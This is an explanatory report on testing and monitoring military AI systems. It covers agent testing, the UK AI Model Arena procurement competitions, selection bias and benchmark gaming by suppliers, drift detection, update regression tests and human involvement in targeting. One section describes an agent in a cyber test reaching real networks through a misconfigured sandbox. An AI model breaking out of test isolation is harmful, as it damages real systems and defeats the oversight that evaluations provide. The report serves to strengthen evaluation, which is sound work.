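Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they relied on assumptions that hold less well for agents. One assumption is that testers can sort cases into groups and try an example from each. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an agent proposes moving two units. The first is a maintenance unit moving between support areas. The second is protecting the main force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before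 it went into action. A tester who grouped both moves as "unit reassignments" and tried only the first would miss the dangerous one.

Another assumption is that repeated trials sample a stable process. Language models can give different answers to the same question, even with settings that users expect to prevent this. An agent magnifies this variation because each step depends on the last. An agent with a 98% chance of getting each step right has only a 55% chance of completing 30 independent steps without a mistake (0.98³⁰). The real figure could be higher if the agent corrects itself, or lower if one mistake makes the next more likely.

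Testers therefore need to run each scenario many times and report how much the results vary. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs may look good on average, but a headquarters that uses it for five such tasks has only about a one in three chance of all five succeeding. Ten runs of one scenario also can't replace ten different scenarios, for the same reason that frames from one flight can't replace more flights.

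An agent with a memory may behave differently in June than it did when testers examined it in March, even if nobody has updated its software. In another of the scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of shipping and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own guesses, without separating them from what the sensors detected. Wiping its memory would restore the version that passed the test but would also remove much of what makes it useful. Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires.

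The paper reviews methods rather than reporting an experiment, so it doesn't show how often agents fail in headquarters. It concludes that the existing evidence can't support broad claims about how such a system behaves, though mature methods can support narrower ones. For example, testers might not be able to show that a planning agent always makes sensible decisions, but they could thoroughly check ordinary code that stops it from moving a protecting unit without a commander's approval. The weakness is that someone has to think of each dangerous action beforehand.

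### Keeping tests away from live systems

An agent can do real damage during a test if it is connected to real systems. For example, if testers ask an agent to break into a simulated company's network but a configuration error has connected the agent to the internet, it could break into a real company's systems, even though the testers told it that everything was simulated. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents involving cyber capabilities in which their evaluation programmes had failed. Richard and colleagues treat these failures as a sign that testing still lacks sound engineering standards.

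Telling an agent that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor safeguard. A military test range needs a network with no route to live systems, and passwords that work nowhere else. Someone should also try to break out of the range before the agent is tested there, because the people who set it up may wrongly believe it is isolated. In a military headquarters, a similar mistake could send a test order to a real unit.

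Isolation makes a test less realistic because the range needs copies of maps, sensor feeds and message systems, which will be simpler and tidier than the originals. An agent that performs well there may still struggle with late reports and contradictory messages. One compromise is to connect the agent to live systems in stages, first letting it read data without sending anything, then letting it make proposals that nobody acts on.

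## Comparing suppliers' models before purchase

A unit that wants a model to detect trucks may find dozens on offer, and each supplier has probably tested its model on its own pictures. The scores then depend as much on the pictures as on the models. The AI Model Arena is a platform that runs many suppliers' models through the same test before the Ministry signs a contract. The DAIC developed it with Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests government money in security technology.

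### From a use case to a shortlist

The Ministry begins by choosing a use case, such as finding military vehicles in drone pictures. According to *The AI Model Arena*, which Fawcett (2025) wrote for Advai, the company and the intended users then design a set of tests, suppliers submit trained models through a common interface, and the platform runs the same tests on every model. The results appear on a secure dashboard with live leaderboards. A Ministry spokesperson said in DSEI Gateway's *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025) that the scoring is automatic and uses the same criteria for every supplier.

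The platform should be able to assess up to 100 models at once. Suppliers get feedback to help them improve their models, and several rounds of elimination reduce the field. The best models then go to procurement teams for a closer look, or into new-technology programmes such as the Defence Tech Scaler.

The Defence AI Centre lists four categories of score: performance, reliability, robustness and security. Fawcett defines reliability as consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness as consistent behaviour in edge conditions, and security as consistent behaviour under attack. Performance presumably means how well the model does its task, which for the truck detector might be the share of trucks it finds on a clear day. Testing the detector in mist would measure its robustness, and testing it against printed patterns would measure its security.

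### A naval trial and a drone competition

The Arena grew out of a Royal Navy project with Advai and the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a Home Office unit that brings in outside companies to solve public bodies' data problems. According to the DAIC, the project was the Ministry's first independent side-by-side test of models from several suppliers. None of the organisations seems to have published the task, the number of models or the results, so outsiders can't tell how well the method worked. ACE's case study *Proving the value of the Royal Navy’s AI roadmap* covers different work, on helicopter engine wear and drone detection.

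ACE has published more about a similar comparison for the Joint Maritime Security Centre, which monitors British waters. ACE's *Securing UK waters by increasing maritime awareness* explains that operators there often saw several tracks for a single ship, because radar and the ship's transponder each reported it. ACE ran quick trials of several suppliers' solutions on real historical data. According to its *ACE Annual Review 2024-25* (2025), no single product was enough, and the quality of the data, its preparation and the fit with operations all mattered. The trials gave the Centre a better specification. Choosing a product on its score alone might have led the Centre to buy one that didn't suit it.

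The DAIC aimed to have the Arena running by its conference in March 2026, and the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* reports that it went live that month. The clearest public record of its use since then is the *UK4 Notice* of 3 September 2026, in which the Ministry of Defence invited suppliers to compete to provide object detection for swarms of autonomous drones operating over land. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy on a tender-tracking site, gives the value as £2.5 million. The sponsor was Taskforce RAID, which reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, according to its government web page, *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*.

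The Ministry planned three stages. Suppliers would enter models between 16 September and 11 October, and those who progressed would work with military users on more representative data from 14 to 30 October. Successful suppliers would continue developing their models in early 2027. The two days between the first two stages would give human reviewers very little time, but the schedule is feasible with automatic scoring.

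By early December 2026 the Ministry did not seem to have published results from this competition or any other in the Arena. The Pentagon has been more open about its Drone Dominance programme. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* reports that Skycutter, a British manufacturer, won the first round, which earned it orders. That competition was for complete drones, and the Ministry has a better reason for secrecy about detection software, because an enemy could exploit the conditions in which it fails. But the Ministry could safely publish how many models entered, how many pictures it used and how close the scores were, which outsiders need to know to judge how much a first place means.

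### What the Arena replaces

According to Fawcett, government buyers used to rely on experts who reviewed systems one at a time, while suppliers offered "slick demos". Buyers then often paid for long pilots that produced too little evidence for a decision. The Arena is a clear improvement on a demonstration because the buyer chooses the pictures. When a supplier shows its detector finding 20 trucks out of 20, it has probably chosen the pictures itself.

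Advai, which sells the Arena, claims that it can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. The company gives no figures to support this, though the number of models is plausible because testers have to collect and label the pictures only once. But unlike an automatic test of the model alone, a pilot can also show whether analysts use the marks sensibly and whether the software works with the unit's other systems.

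The DAIC expects any model that the Arena selects to be tested more comprehensively before deployment. In the same statement, it wrote that the approach "will ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques". That is too optimistic for a test designed to rank many models. A few hundred pictures may be enough to separate good detectors from bad ones, but a detector that makes no errors on 400 pictures could still have a true error rate of almost 1 in 130.

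Like other test evidence, a good result applies only to the use the testers had in mind. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells think the Arena could reveal some risks of wider use early, if suppliers and customers use it to test likely limits and connections as well as compare scores. They add that a test before deployment can't establish what will happen once several organisations rely on the tool.

### The luckiest of 100 models

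Suppose 100 suppliers enter truck detectors that are all exactly 80% accurate, and the testers try each on its own random set of 400 pictures. The scores will differ because some detectors will get easier pictures than others. The standard error of each score, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the winner will score about 85%.

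The unit that buys the model will expect 15 errors in every 100 pictures and get 20, even though the test was fair and nobody cheated. The gap depends on how many models enter and how many pictures the testers use.

| Equally good models entered | Average top score with 400 pictures each | Average top score with 2,500 pictures each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.1% | 81.2% |
| 30 | 84.1% | 81.6% |
| 100 | 85.0% | 82.0% |

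The effect is larger if the pictures come in groups from the same flights. If 400 pictures provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, the highest score among 100 equally good models will be about 90%.

The Arena tests every model on the same pictures. Some pictures are hard for almost any detector, so the scores tend to rise and fall together, and one model is less likely to beat the others by luck. Let *r* measure how far the models fail on the same pictures, from 0 if their errors coincide only by chance to 1 if they fail on exactly the same ones. On average, the top score is too high by about 5 × √(1 − *r*) percentage points. If *r* is 0.5, the winner will score about 83.5% on average, instead of the 85% expected when *r* is 0.

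But all the models are now tested on the same set of pictures, which may happen to be easier or harder than usual. If *r* is 1, they will all get the same score, which could easily be 78% or 82%, and testing more models won't reveal the error.

Testing two models on the same pictures is a much better way to compare them than using separate sets. Suppose one scores 84% and the other 81%. With separate sets of 400 pictures, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the three-point gap could easily be chance. With the same 400 pictures, the testers can ignore those that both models got right or both got wrong. If only 40 pictures remain, and the higher-scoring model is right on 26 of them, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. The gap is then reasonable evidence of a real difference, provided the testers did not pick the higher-scoring model because it came top of 100 models.

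To correct the winning model's score, the testers can run the model on new pictures that neither they nor the supplier have used. Luck in the first test doesn't carry over, so a detector that scored 85% but is really 80% accurate will average 80% on the second test. The buyer should use the second score. If the testers run ten finalists on the new pictures and the buyer again picks the one with the highest score, that score will again tend to be somewhat too high. A larger second test reduces this error, and a third set of pictures, used only for the chosen model, removes it.

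In practice some models are better than others, and the competition will tend to find them. Suppose the models' true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of two points, and each model is again tested on its own 400 pictures. The top score will average about 87%, but the true accuracy of the model that gets it will be about 83.5%, so half of its lead over the average model is luck. The best model will be about 85% accurate but will often not come first. If the testers instead give the top ten a second test with 2,500 new pictures and choose the winner of that, its true accuracy will average about 84.5%, so the second test also helps the buyer find a better product.

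The Ministry could have used the second stage of the drone competition to compare suppliers' models, since that stage used more representative data. But suppliers were also meant to improve their models during it, so the Ministry would have needed to withhold some of the pictures from them for the comparison.

### Leaked pictures and tuned models

If a supplier has already seen a quarter of the test pictures and its detector has memorised the answers, a detector that is 80% accurate on new pictures will score 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80 = 85%. The 5-point gain is as large as the advantage the best of 100 models had by luck, but repeating the test on the same pictures won't remove it.

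Test pictures can leak unintentionally. The DSEI Gateway article reports that the Arena will use either open-source data or data from the Ministry. Many suppliers build detectors from models trained on huge collections of public pictures, which may already include a public test picture without the supplier knowing. The Ministry's own pictures are safer if the models run on the Arena's computers, because each test run on a supplier's computers would give the supplier pictures it must not see.

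Suppliers can also tune a model to a test they have never seen by submitting many versions and keeping the one that scores best. A supplier that enters 27 equally good versions of an 80% detector, with *r* again at 0.5, can expect its best version to score almost 83% on 400 shared pictures. The figure of 27 comes from a 2025 paper in which Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, an unrelated public ranking of language models, before it released Llama 4.

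Fawcett argues that the Arena avoids the problem by testing models in varied, realistic scenarios instead of on a narrow, fixed dataset. Variety makes answers harder to memorise, but a fair comparison needs identical tests for every model. The tests therefore have to stay fixed during a competition, and suppliers who get feedback can adapt to them. For example, a supplier told that its detector is "weak in fog" might train it on thousands of pictures with artificial fog, which may raise its score without improving its performance in real fog.

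Tuning models to a test may change their ranking less than their scores. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new pictures for ImageNet, a public test that researchers had used for years. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures but mostly kept their order. The researchers attributed the drop more to slightly harder pictures than to tuning. However, those models came largely from academic competition, and suppliers competing for a contract may try harder to exploit a test.

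The DAIC could keep most of the benefit of feedback by using one set of pictures for the leaderboard and a second set, with no feedback, for the final decision. It could also limit how many versions each supplier may enter and record how many each one tried.

### Four scores and one ranking

A buyer who wants a single winner must combine the four categories. The Ministry and Advai do not seem to have published any weights, or to have explained whether the leaderboards combine the categories. Suppose three detectors get the following scores out of 100. The last column is a weighted total, in which performance counts for 60% and the other three categories share the rest equally.

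| Detector | Performance | Reliability | Robustness | Security | Total, equal weights | Total, performance at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 90 | 72 | 60 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| B | 86 | 86 | 82 | 78 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| C | 97 | 95 | 90 | 30 | 78.0 | 86.9 |

Detector B ranks first when all categories have equal weight, but last when performance counts for 60% of the score. Detector C then ranks first, although it fails 70% of the security tests. C might suit an analyst searching old photographs, but a unit whose enemy will try to fool the detector should reject C, however well it does in the other categories.

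Giving every category equal weight is still a judgement about what matters. If performance and reliability both describe behaviour in normal conditions, half of the total score reflects how a model behaves in good weather with no enemy interference. Test difficulty also affects how much a category counts. If the testers use such weak attacks that every model scores between 94 and 96 for security, that category will hardly affect the ranking, whatever its weight.

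A safer method is to set a minimum score in each category, then rank the models that pass according to what matters most to the user. With a minimum of 70, only B would remain. The minimum should allow for chance, because a detector that resists 72% of such attacks in the long run has a 29% chance of scoring below 70 in a test of 100 attacks.

### Proposals for a permanent Arena

*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief by Di Cooke for the American think tank CSIS, describes the Arena as a working pilot that has not been made permanent. The Ministry's new procurement route for software and AI, open since April 2026, is meant to take three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Cooke wants the Arena to have enough capacity to support the faster route.

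Cooke proposes ringfenced funding, more use cases, and a published plan so that suppliers know about future tasks in advance. The DAIC would continue to run the Arena, and the Ministry's commercial staff would buy extra testing capacity when needed. The plan would give small companies time to prepare, though the DAIC would have to describe the tasks without revealing the tests.

The Arena would also test models at the appropriate level of secrecy. Dstl would provide secure facilities and help design the tests and the attacks. Using secret material could make the results much more relevant, because the best pictures of enemy equipment are often secret. The platform that ACE used for its maritime trial is approved only for material up to Official-Sensitive, well below Secret. Classified pictures are also harder to leak. But suppliers without cleared staff could receive only vague feedback about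 why their models failed, which would weaken one of the Arena's main attractions for small companies.

Cooke's other proposal is to use Arena results to monitor systems after purchase. There is no defined process for this, so the DAIC would specify how to use the results to fill in the model card and the risk assessment. Teams would then compare the system's performance in service with its Arena results, and a large enough difference would trigger a new evaluation.

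This would give monitoring teams a starting point they might otherwise lack, but the choice of score matters. If the model card records the winning 85% for a detector that is really 80% accurate, the monitoring team will see an apparent fall of five points as soon as the unit starts using it. The team may then spend weeks looking for a change in the terrain or the camera, or decide that such falls are normal and ignore a real one later. The card should therefore record the score from the second, unseen test, along with the number of pictures and the test conditions.

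## Monitoring a system after it enters service

A system that passed its tests can get worse without anyone changing it. For example, the enemy may repaint its trucks, or the image supplier may change the file format. "Drift" is engineers' term for a change over time in a system's inputs or performance. "Distribution shift" is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data it meets in use. In her CSIS brief, Cooke warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use.

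### What JSP 936 requires

The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor the operating environment at a "contextually appropriate rate" and the system's performance at an "appropriate rate". It recommends that a subject expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions. If monitoring shows that an operational system has left its acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it for review.

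The Ministry gives no number for either rate, and a single number could hardly suit both a chatbot that answers questions about leave and a drone that proposes targets. But without a number, a unit that checks the truck detector once a year can call that appropriate, and an auditor would struggle to prove otherwise. The directive also doesn't specify who must do the monitoring. It does list monitoring and reporting throughout a system's life as a typical objective of planning, so an approver could ask for a proposed rate before the project starts.

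The Ministry suggests in its security rules that systems may need to monitor themselves with minimal manual interference. Software can monitor its inputs well because it already receives them, but it can't check whether its outputs are correct, such as whether a truck it detected under trees was really there.

### Whether the inputs have changed

Software can check some limits of the ODD with a simple rule. If the unit approved the detector for daylight between May and October, the software can read the date and time on each picture and warn the analyst when they fall outside those limits. It can also check for damaged files or a missing colour channel. The European Defence Agency recommends checking for data errors directly instead of waiting for the model's performance to fall.

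The mix of conditions inside the ODD can also change. To measure this, the team sorts pictures into categories and compares the share in each category during testing, *p*, with the share in use, *q*:

distance = ½ × the sum of |*p* − *q*| over all categories

The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose 70% of the test pictures showed open ground and 30% showed woodland, and this week's pictures are split equally. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of this week's pictures would have to change category to match the test mix.

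Some of that difference could be chance, particularly if the pictures come from only a few flights. If the drone makes 30 flights a week, the team can draw 30 flights at random from the test data, calculate their distance from the whole test set, and repeat this 1,000 times. The team should draw whole flights rather than single pictures. If 990 of the distances are below 0.12, a weekly distance of 0.2 probably reflects a real change.

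The distance doesn't show whether the change matters. Suppose the detector errs on 2% of open-ground pictures and 42% of woodland pictures. With the tested mix, which is 30% woodland, it errs on 14% of pictures overall. If the woodland share rises to 50%, the error rate rises to 22%, but if the share falls to 10%, the error rate falls to 6%. Both changes give a distance of 0.2.

This method also misses changes that the categories don't describe. Pictures of trucks under a new type of netting would still count as woodland pictures. And if the enemy starts moving troops in civilian lorries, the pictures may look the same as before even though the right answer has changed.

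### Whether outputs or confidence have shifted

A team can also track the share of pictures the detector marks and its average confidence in those marks. The team can do this within hours, without knowing which marks are right. A sudden fall in confidence is a useful warning, but a fall in the share of pictures marked could mean either that the detector is missing trucks or that the enemy has moved them.

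Confidence can also stay high while accuracy collapses, as it did in the US Air Force test where a program was 90% confident and right about 25% of the time. A calibration check looks for this. The team takes a sample of outputs for which it knows the truth, groups them by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

calibration error = the sum over groups of (share of the sample in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

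Suppose analysts check 200 marks from a busy supply route. In 100 of them the detector was about 95% confident, and 80 were right. In the other 100 it was about 70% confident, and 68 were right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. Most of it comes from the more confident group, where 20% of the marks were wrong and an analyst would have expected 5%. The two-point gap in the other group could easily be due to chance.

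If the detector is well calibrated, its average confidence gives a quick estimate of the share of its marks that are correct. But calibration often worsens on unfamiliar inputs, so the estimate is least reliable for those inputs, where the team most needs it.

A detector can have a good calibration score without being useful. For example, if its confidence and accuracy both fall to 60%, its calibration error is zero. The calibration check also covers only the objects that the detector marked, so it doesn't account for trucks that the detector missed.

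### Whether the outputs prove right

The most direct way to monitor a system is to count its errors. If a team tested each week's count separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It would also ignore the evidence from earlier weeks, which a control chart takes into account. One version, the cumulative sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, works well for detecting small, lasting changes.

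Suppose the detector was right in 90% of test cases, and the unit wants to know if this falls to 85%. The error rate would then have risen from 10% to 15%, so each error is 1.5 times as likely as before, and each correct answer is 0.944 times as likely (85/90). The logarithms of these two numbers are 0.405 and −0.057, a ratio of about 7 to −1. This gives a rule that a clerk could follow on paper:

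1. Start the score at 0.
2. Add 7 for each error and subtract 1 for each correct answer, but never go below 0.
3. Raise the alarm when the score reaches 40.

While the detector is 90% accurate, the score tends to fall by 0.2 per case (0.1 × 7 − 0.9 × 1), so it keeps returning to zero. At 85% accuracy, it tends to rise by 0.2 per case. These settings produce a false alarm about once every 800 cases. If accuracy falls to 85%, the alarm comes after about 130 cases on average. Six errors in a row trigger the alarm immediately.

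The chart can mislead a team that starts from the wrong baseline, such as the inflated score of a competition winner. It also averages over conditions, so if most cases are on open ground, the detector could become useless in woodland without triggering an alert.

Users can also change what the chart measures. The European Defence Agency warns of hidden feedback loops, in which people gradually start choosing the inputs they prefer for an AI system. If analysts learn that the detector performs poorly in woodland and stop giving it woodland pictures, its recorded accuracy will rise even though the software has not improved.

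### When the truth comes late

To score an output as right or wrong, somebody has to find out what was really there. The number of confirmed cases therefore limits how soon a team can detect a decline. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard formula for a single test is:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250

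The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. If the unit confirms ten cases a week, it needs 25 weeks. The time needed depends heavily on the size of the fall.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Time at ten cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | About 1,470 | Nearly three years |
| 85% | About 250 | 25 weeks |
| 80% | About 70 | 7 weeks |
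| 70% | About 20 | 2 weeks |

If the detector processes 1,000 pictures a week, a five-percentage-point fall in accuracy adds 50 errors a week, or 1,250 over the 25 weeks. If each confirmation takes six weeks to arrive, the result is available after 31 weeks.

The control chart would raise the alarm after about 13 weeks on average, but mainly because it allows more false alarms. Over 25 weeks, the chance of a false alarm would be about one in four. With so few confirmed cases, a team has to accept either slow detection or frequent false alarms.

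A team can also use the formula to work out an "appropriate rate". If the unit can tolerate at most 200 extra errors, it has to detect the fall within four weeks. That requires 250 confirmed cases in that time, or about 63 a week instead of ten. An approver could challenge the weekly figure, or the limit of 200 errors, much more easily than the word "appropriate".

Intelligence systems suffer most from late truth, because a missed convoy is not visible at once, as an uncrewed vehicle's wrong turn is. Confirmation may depend on a captured document or a prisoner's account months later. (Some operational systems, such as the one that proposes artillery targets, have the same problem.)

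The available confirmations are also a biased sample. Analysts look at marked pictures, so they find false alarms quickly, but they rarely look at unmarked ones, where any missed trucks would be. If trucks are rare, a random sample of unmarked pictures is unlikely to include a missed truck unless the sample is very large. Suppose ten in every 10,000 pictures show a truck, and the detector marks 95% of those and wrongly marks 5% of the rest. In 20,000 pictures, it misses one truck on average and marks about 1,000 pictures. Analysts would have to look through the other 19,000 to find that truck, which would take more than 50 hours at ten seconds a picture.

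The unit could more easily fly the drone over its own trucks, whose positions it knows. Ten such cases a week, each from a separate flight, would double the number of cases confirmed each week and halve the 25 weeks. This test would catch a faulty camera or a bad software update, even though friendly trucks differ from enemy ones. The unit could also use other sources, such as radio intercepts. When an intercept reveals a convoy, someone can check whether the detector marked it, although this covers only convoys that use their radios.

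When the correct answer emerges late, a unit can use it to score old outputs only if it has kept the necessary records. The European Defence Agency therefore recommends recording a model's outputs, along with the data and details of the model and system, so that people can evaluate the outputs afterwards. For example, if a document captured in January gives the route a convoy took the previous September, the unit needs the September pictures, the detector's marks on them and a record of which version was running. The Agency also wants these logs to reach engineers who know the subject, which it says is often difficult because the computer running the model may not hold all the information they need.

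In June 2025 Luke Pollard, then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that intelligence assessments using AI must meet the same standards as any others. He said these standards ensure "objectivity, rigour, and auditability", according to *Armed Forces*, Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary answers. They should help a reader trace how an analyst reached a conclusion. But they apply to assessments, and a model's performance can fall by five points without making any single assessment look careless. If each assessment recorded which AI outputs it relied on, the unit could score both the model and the analyst against what it later learned.

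### Testing an update

When monitoring shows that a tool's performance has declined, the unit can restrict it to conditions where it still works, withdraw it, or ask for a new version. The new version may have lost abilities the old one had, because training a model on new data can erase what it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting).

Testers use a regression test to check whether an updated system has lost any abilities. They run the new version on cases that earlier versions have already faced. The European Defence Agency recommends defining a "golden data set" for this. Suppose the set has 1,000 pictures, and the old version of a detector got 940 right while the new one, retrained on snow, gets 945 right. The new version corrects 35 of the old errors but makes 30 new ones. If 25 of the new errors are trucks in woodland, the detector has lost an ability that the unit may need in spring.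 Testers should therefore compare totals and also look at the pictures that only the old version got right.

The golden set must contain enough pictures of each condition. If the detector's success rate with woodland trucks falls from 95% to 80% and the set contains only ten of them, the detector still has a 38% chance of finding at least nine. The supplier must not train the detector on the golden set or use scores on it to choose among dozens of versions.

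Two of the methods the Agency describes help when the team has few correct answers to check the system's outputs against. One is metamorphic testing, in which the team changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. A mirrored image of a road, for example, should contain the same number of trucks as the original. If the detector finds three in one image and two in the other, it has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the correct number. But the test will not reveal a truck that the detector misses in both images.

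The other method is to run the new version in the background on live data while the unit keeps using the old one. If the two disagree on 40 of 1,000 pictures, analysts can compare the versions by checking only those 40. This doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, so analysts still need some pictures with known answers.

### Routine refresh or material change

An update may no longer be useful by the time it has been fully tested and approved. According to the CSIS brief, the European Defence Agency noted in 2025 that defence needs model updates too often to repeat the full qualification cycle for each one. The Agency wanted new ways to formalise the trade-off between safety and the pace of operations. A working group's annex that the Agency published the same year is stricter. In its ten-step process, any change to a component of a deployed system sends the system back at least to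 the integration stage, two steps before monitoring.

In the CSIS brief, Cooke proposes a faster British route for some updates. Retraining on new operational data within the same operational domain would count as routine. A new architecture, a new domain or a different level of risk would count as a material change and require full requalification. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) would publish criteria tied to the JSP 936 risk ratings, and each programme's technical and assurance authority would decide whether an update could take the faster route.

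For the truck detector, retraining on this summer's pictures would be a routine change, while retraining on pictures of snow would be material because it extends the ODD into winter. A new camera is harder to classify because the terrain and the task stay the same, but the pictures may differ enough to ruin the detector's performance. It would be safer to treat a new camera as material until tests show that it makes little difference.

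There is a good case for a faster route than full requalification. Suppose the detector's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%, and a retrained version would restore it to 90%. If full requalification takes 12 weeks and the unit processes 1,000 pictures a week, the old version will make 600 extra errors in that time. A quick check would let the unit switch at once, but with, say, a 5% chance that the new version has a hidden fault that cuts its accuracy to 60% for three weeks before anyone notices. The expected number of extra errors from that risk is 0.05 × 300 × 3 = 45. For a tool that helps analysts search pictures, the faster route is clearly better. For a system that proposes targets, a single hidden fault could kill civilians, so full requalification could easily be the better choice.

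Cooke's distinction classifies an update by what the developers changed, which is a poor guide to what the model will do. Retraining on ordinary summer pictures can make a model forget something it had learned. The enemy also has some control over new operational data, and could park decoys where the drone will photograph them, hoping that the pictures end up in the next training set. An update should therefore no longer count as routine if it fails a regression test in any important condition. JSP 936 requires regression tests for both kinds of update, so a faster route could shorten approvals and field trials, but it could not drop the regression tests unless the Ministry changed its policy.

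Small losses in performance can also add up. If the rules allow a drop of half a percentage point with each routine update, performance can fall by five points over ten updates without breaking the rules. Testers should compare each new version with the one senior officials originally approved, as well as with the previous one.

Frequent updates make monitoring harder too. If the unit replaces the detector every four weeks and confirms ten cases a week, it has only 40 cases to judge each version by. Accuracy would then have to fall from 90% to about 75% for the unit to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The unit would have to rely more on tests before each release, or pool cases from several versions and accept that it may not know which version caused a problem.

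### Deciding when to retrain

Teams often disagree about whether a decline is bad enough to justify retraining. Cooke wants contracts to set the conditions for retraining in advance and name the person who decides. The CSIS brief proposes four triggers: signs of declining performance, incident reports from operators, significant changes in the operating environment and changes to UK defence policy. The Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) would take routine decisions, using criteria that the DAIC publishes, and pass material changes up the approval chain.

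A trigger is only useful if it is precise. "Signs of declining performance" is as open to argument as "an appropriate rate". The truck detector's contract could require a decision within two weeks if the control chart reaches 40, if the distance between the tested and current terrain exceeds 0.12 for two consecutive weeks, or if operators report three missed convoys in a month. The trigger should lead to a decision rather than automatic retraining, because the cause may be something retraining would not fix, such as a dirty lens.

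RAISOs may not be the right people to take routine decisions. For example, one RAISO covers the whole of the Royal Navy. If decisions about each ship's software had to wait for that officer, the delay could cancel out the time saved by the faster route. An officer closer to the system could decide more quickly, provided the RAISO could see the decisions and overrule them. The unit also needs a budget for retraining, or the named owner will not be able to choose it.

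### AI in policy documents

The Ministry leaves individual staff to check AI output and does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents, as Thomas reported on 13 November 2026 from a freedom of information request.

Without a central record of AI use, the Ministry can't readily count the policy papers that AI helped to write, or calculate how often the AI was wrong. It would also struggle to trace the consequences of a known fault. Suppose an update in October makes a chatbot misstate the range of certain missiles, and someone notices in December. Officials would have to ask every organisation which papers the chatbot had helped to write in between, and each organisation would have to ask its staff.

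Relying on individuals also wastes evidence. Suppose 200 officials each check five AI-generated statements a week, and the tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. Each official's average would rise from one error every two weeks to three errors every four weeks, which nobody would notice. But together they check 1,000 statements a week. If they reported the results to one place, the Ministry would have the 250 cases it needs in less than two working days. It could then detect a decline much faster in its office software than in its truck detector.

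Each organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence has a RAISO, so records could exist locally, and the finding does not show that the Ministry has none. It also does not show that staff fail to check what AI produces or that the papers contain many errors. Under the directive, the Ministry should record the risk from a high-risk product in the relevant risk register and give the risk's owner information about how the AI was developed and assured.

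The finding also does not prove a breach of JSP 936, which excludes common office tools when the material they produce carries little risk and does not require a central list of AI-assisted documents. It concerns policy documents, so it is poor evidence about how units monitor intelligence or operational systems.

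## Human review of automated outputs

An official who checks a chatbot's draft and an analyst who checks the truck detector's marks both try to find the software's mistakes before anyone acts on them. Project teams can count such a check as a control when they rate a system's risk. The number of mistakes reviewers catch depends on what they can see, how long they have and how much they trust the software.

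### What the Ministry's standard requires

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) says there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. In the Ministry's example, a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons may need its defences to open fire faster than a human could react. The human involvement might then consist of switching the system on and setting its parameters, as with the Phalanx gun.

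In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence wants human involvement at every stage of a system's life, so that people keep "meaningful human control" over what an autonomous system does. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the Dstl researchers Boardman and McNeish, also looks beyond the moment of use. On this view, choosing the training images and defining the operational design domain both count as human involvement. But a team could list a dozen such decisions and still leave nobody able to stop a particular strike.

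The directive partly addresses this by requiring someone to set out, for every agreed use, where people exercise control and who is accountable, and to review both if the use changes. If the truck detector moves from helping analysts to proposing artillery targets, the team can't keep the old arrangement without reviewing it.

American policy is as flexible as the UK's. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the US standard as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise that judgement. The UK and the US could each satisfy their own wording with anything from approving each target to choosing a few settings before a battle.

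British ministers are considering whether to loosen the standard. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported in 2026 that some officials want human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, his reason was that adversaries will not accept the same constraints.

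The Financial Times described the existing constraint as a rule that humans should always choose the targets. The 2022 policy is looser, since it already allows a weapon to pick targets within limits that people have set. Carns's exception may therefore be partly in place, at least for defending ships. Letting a weapon choose targets when nobody had set limits suited to the situation would be a much bigger change.

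### Four ways to involve a person

Besides setting limits in advance, people can be involved in at least four ways. In practice, these ways differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | Example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Decides with advice | An analyst searches pictures using the detector's marks as a guide | Nothing happens |
| Approves each action | An officer must accept each target before the artillery fires | The guns stay silent |
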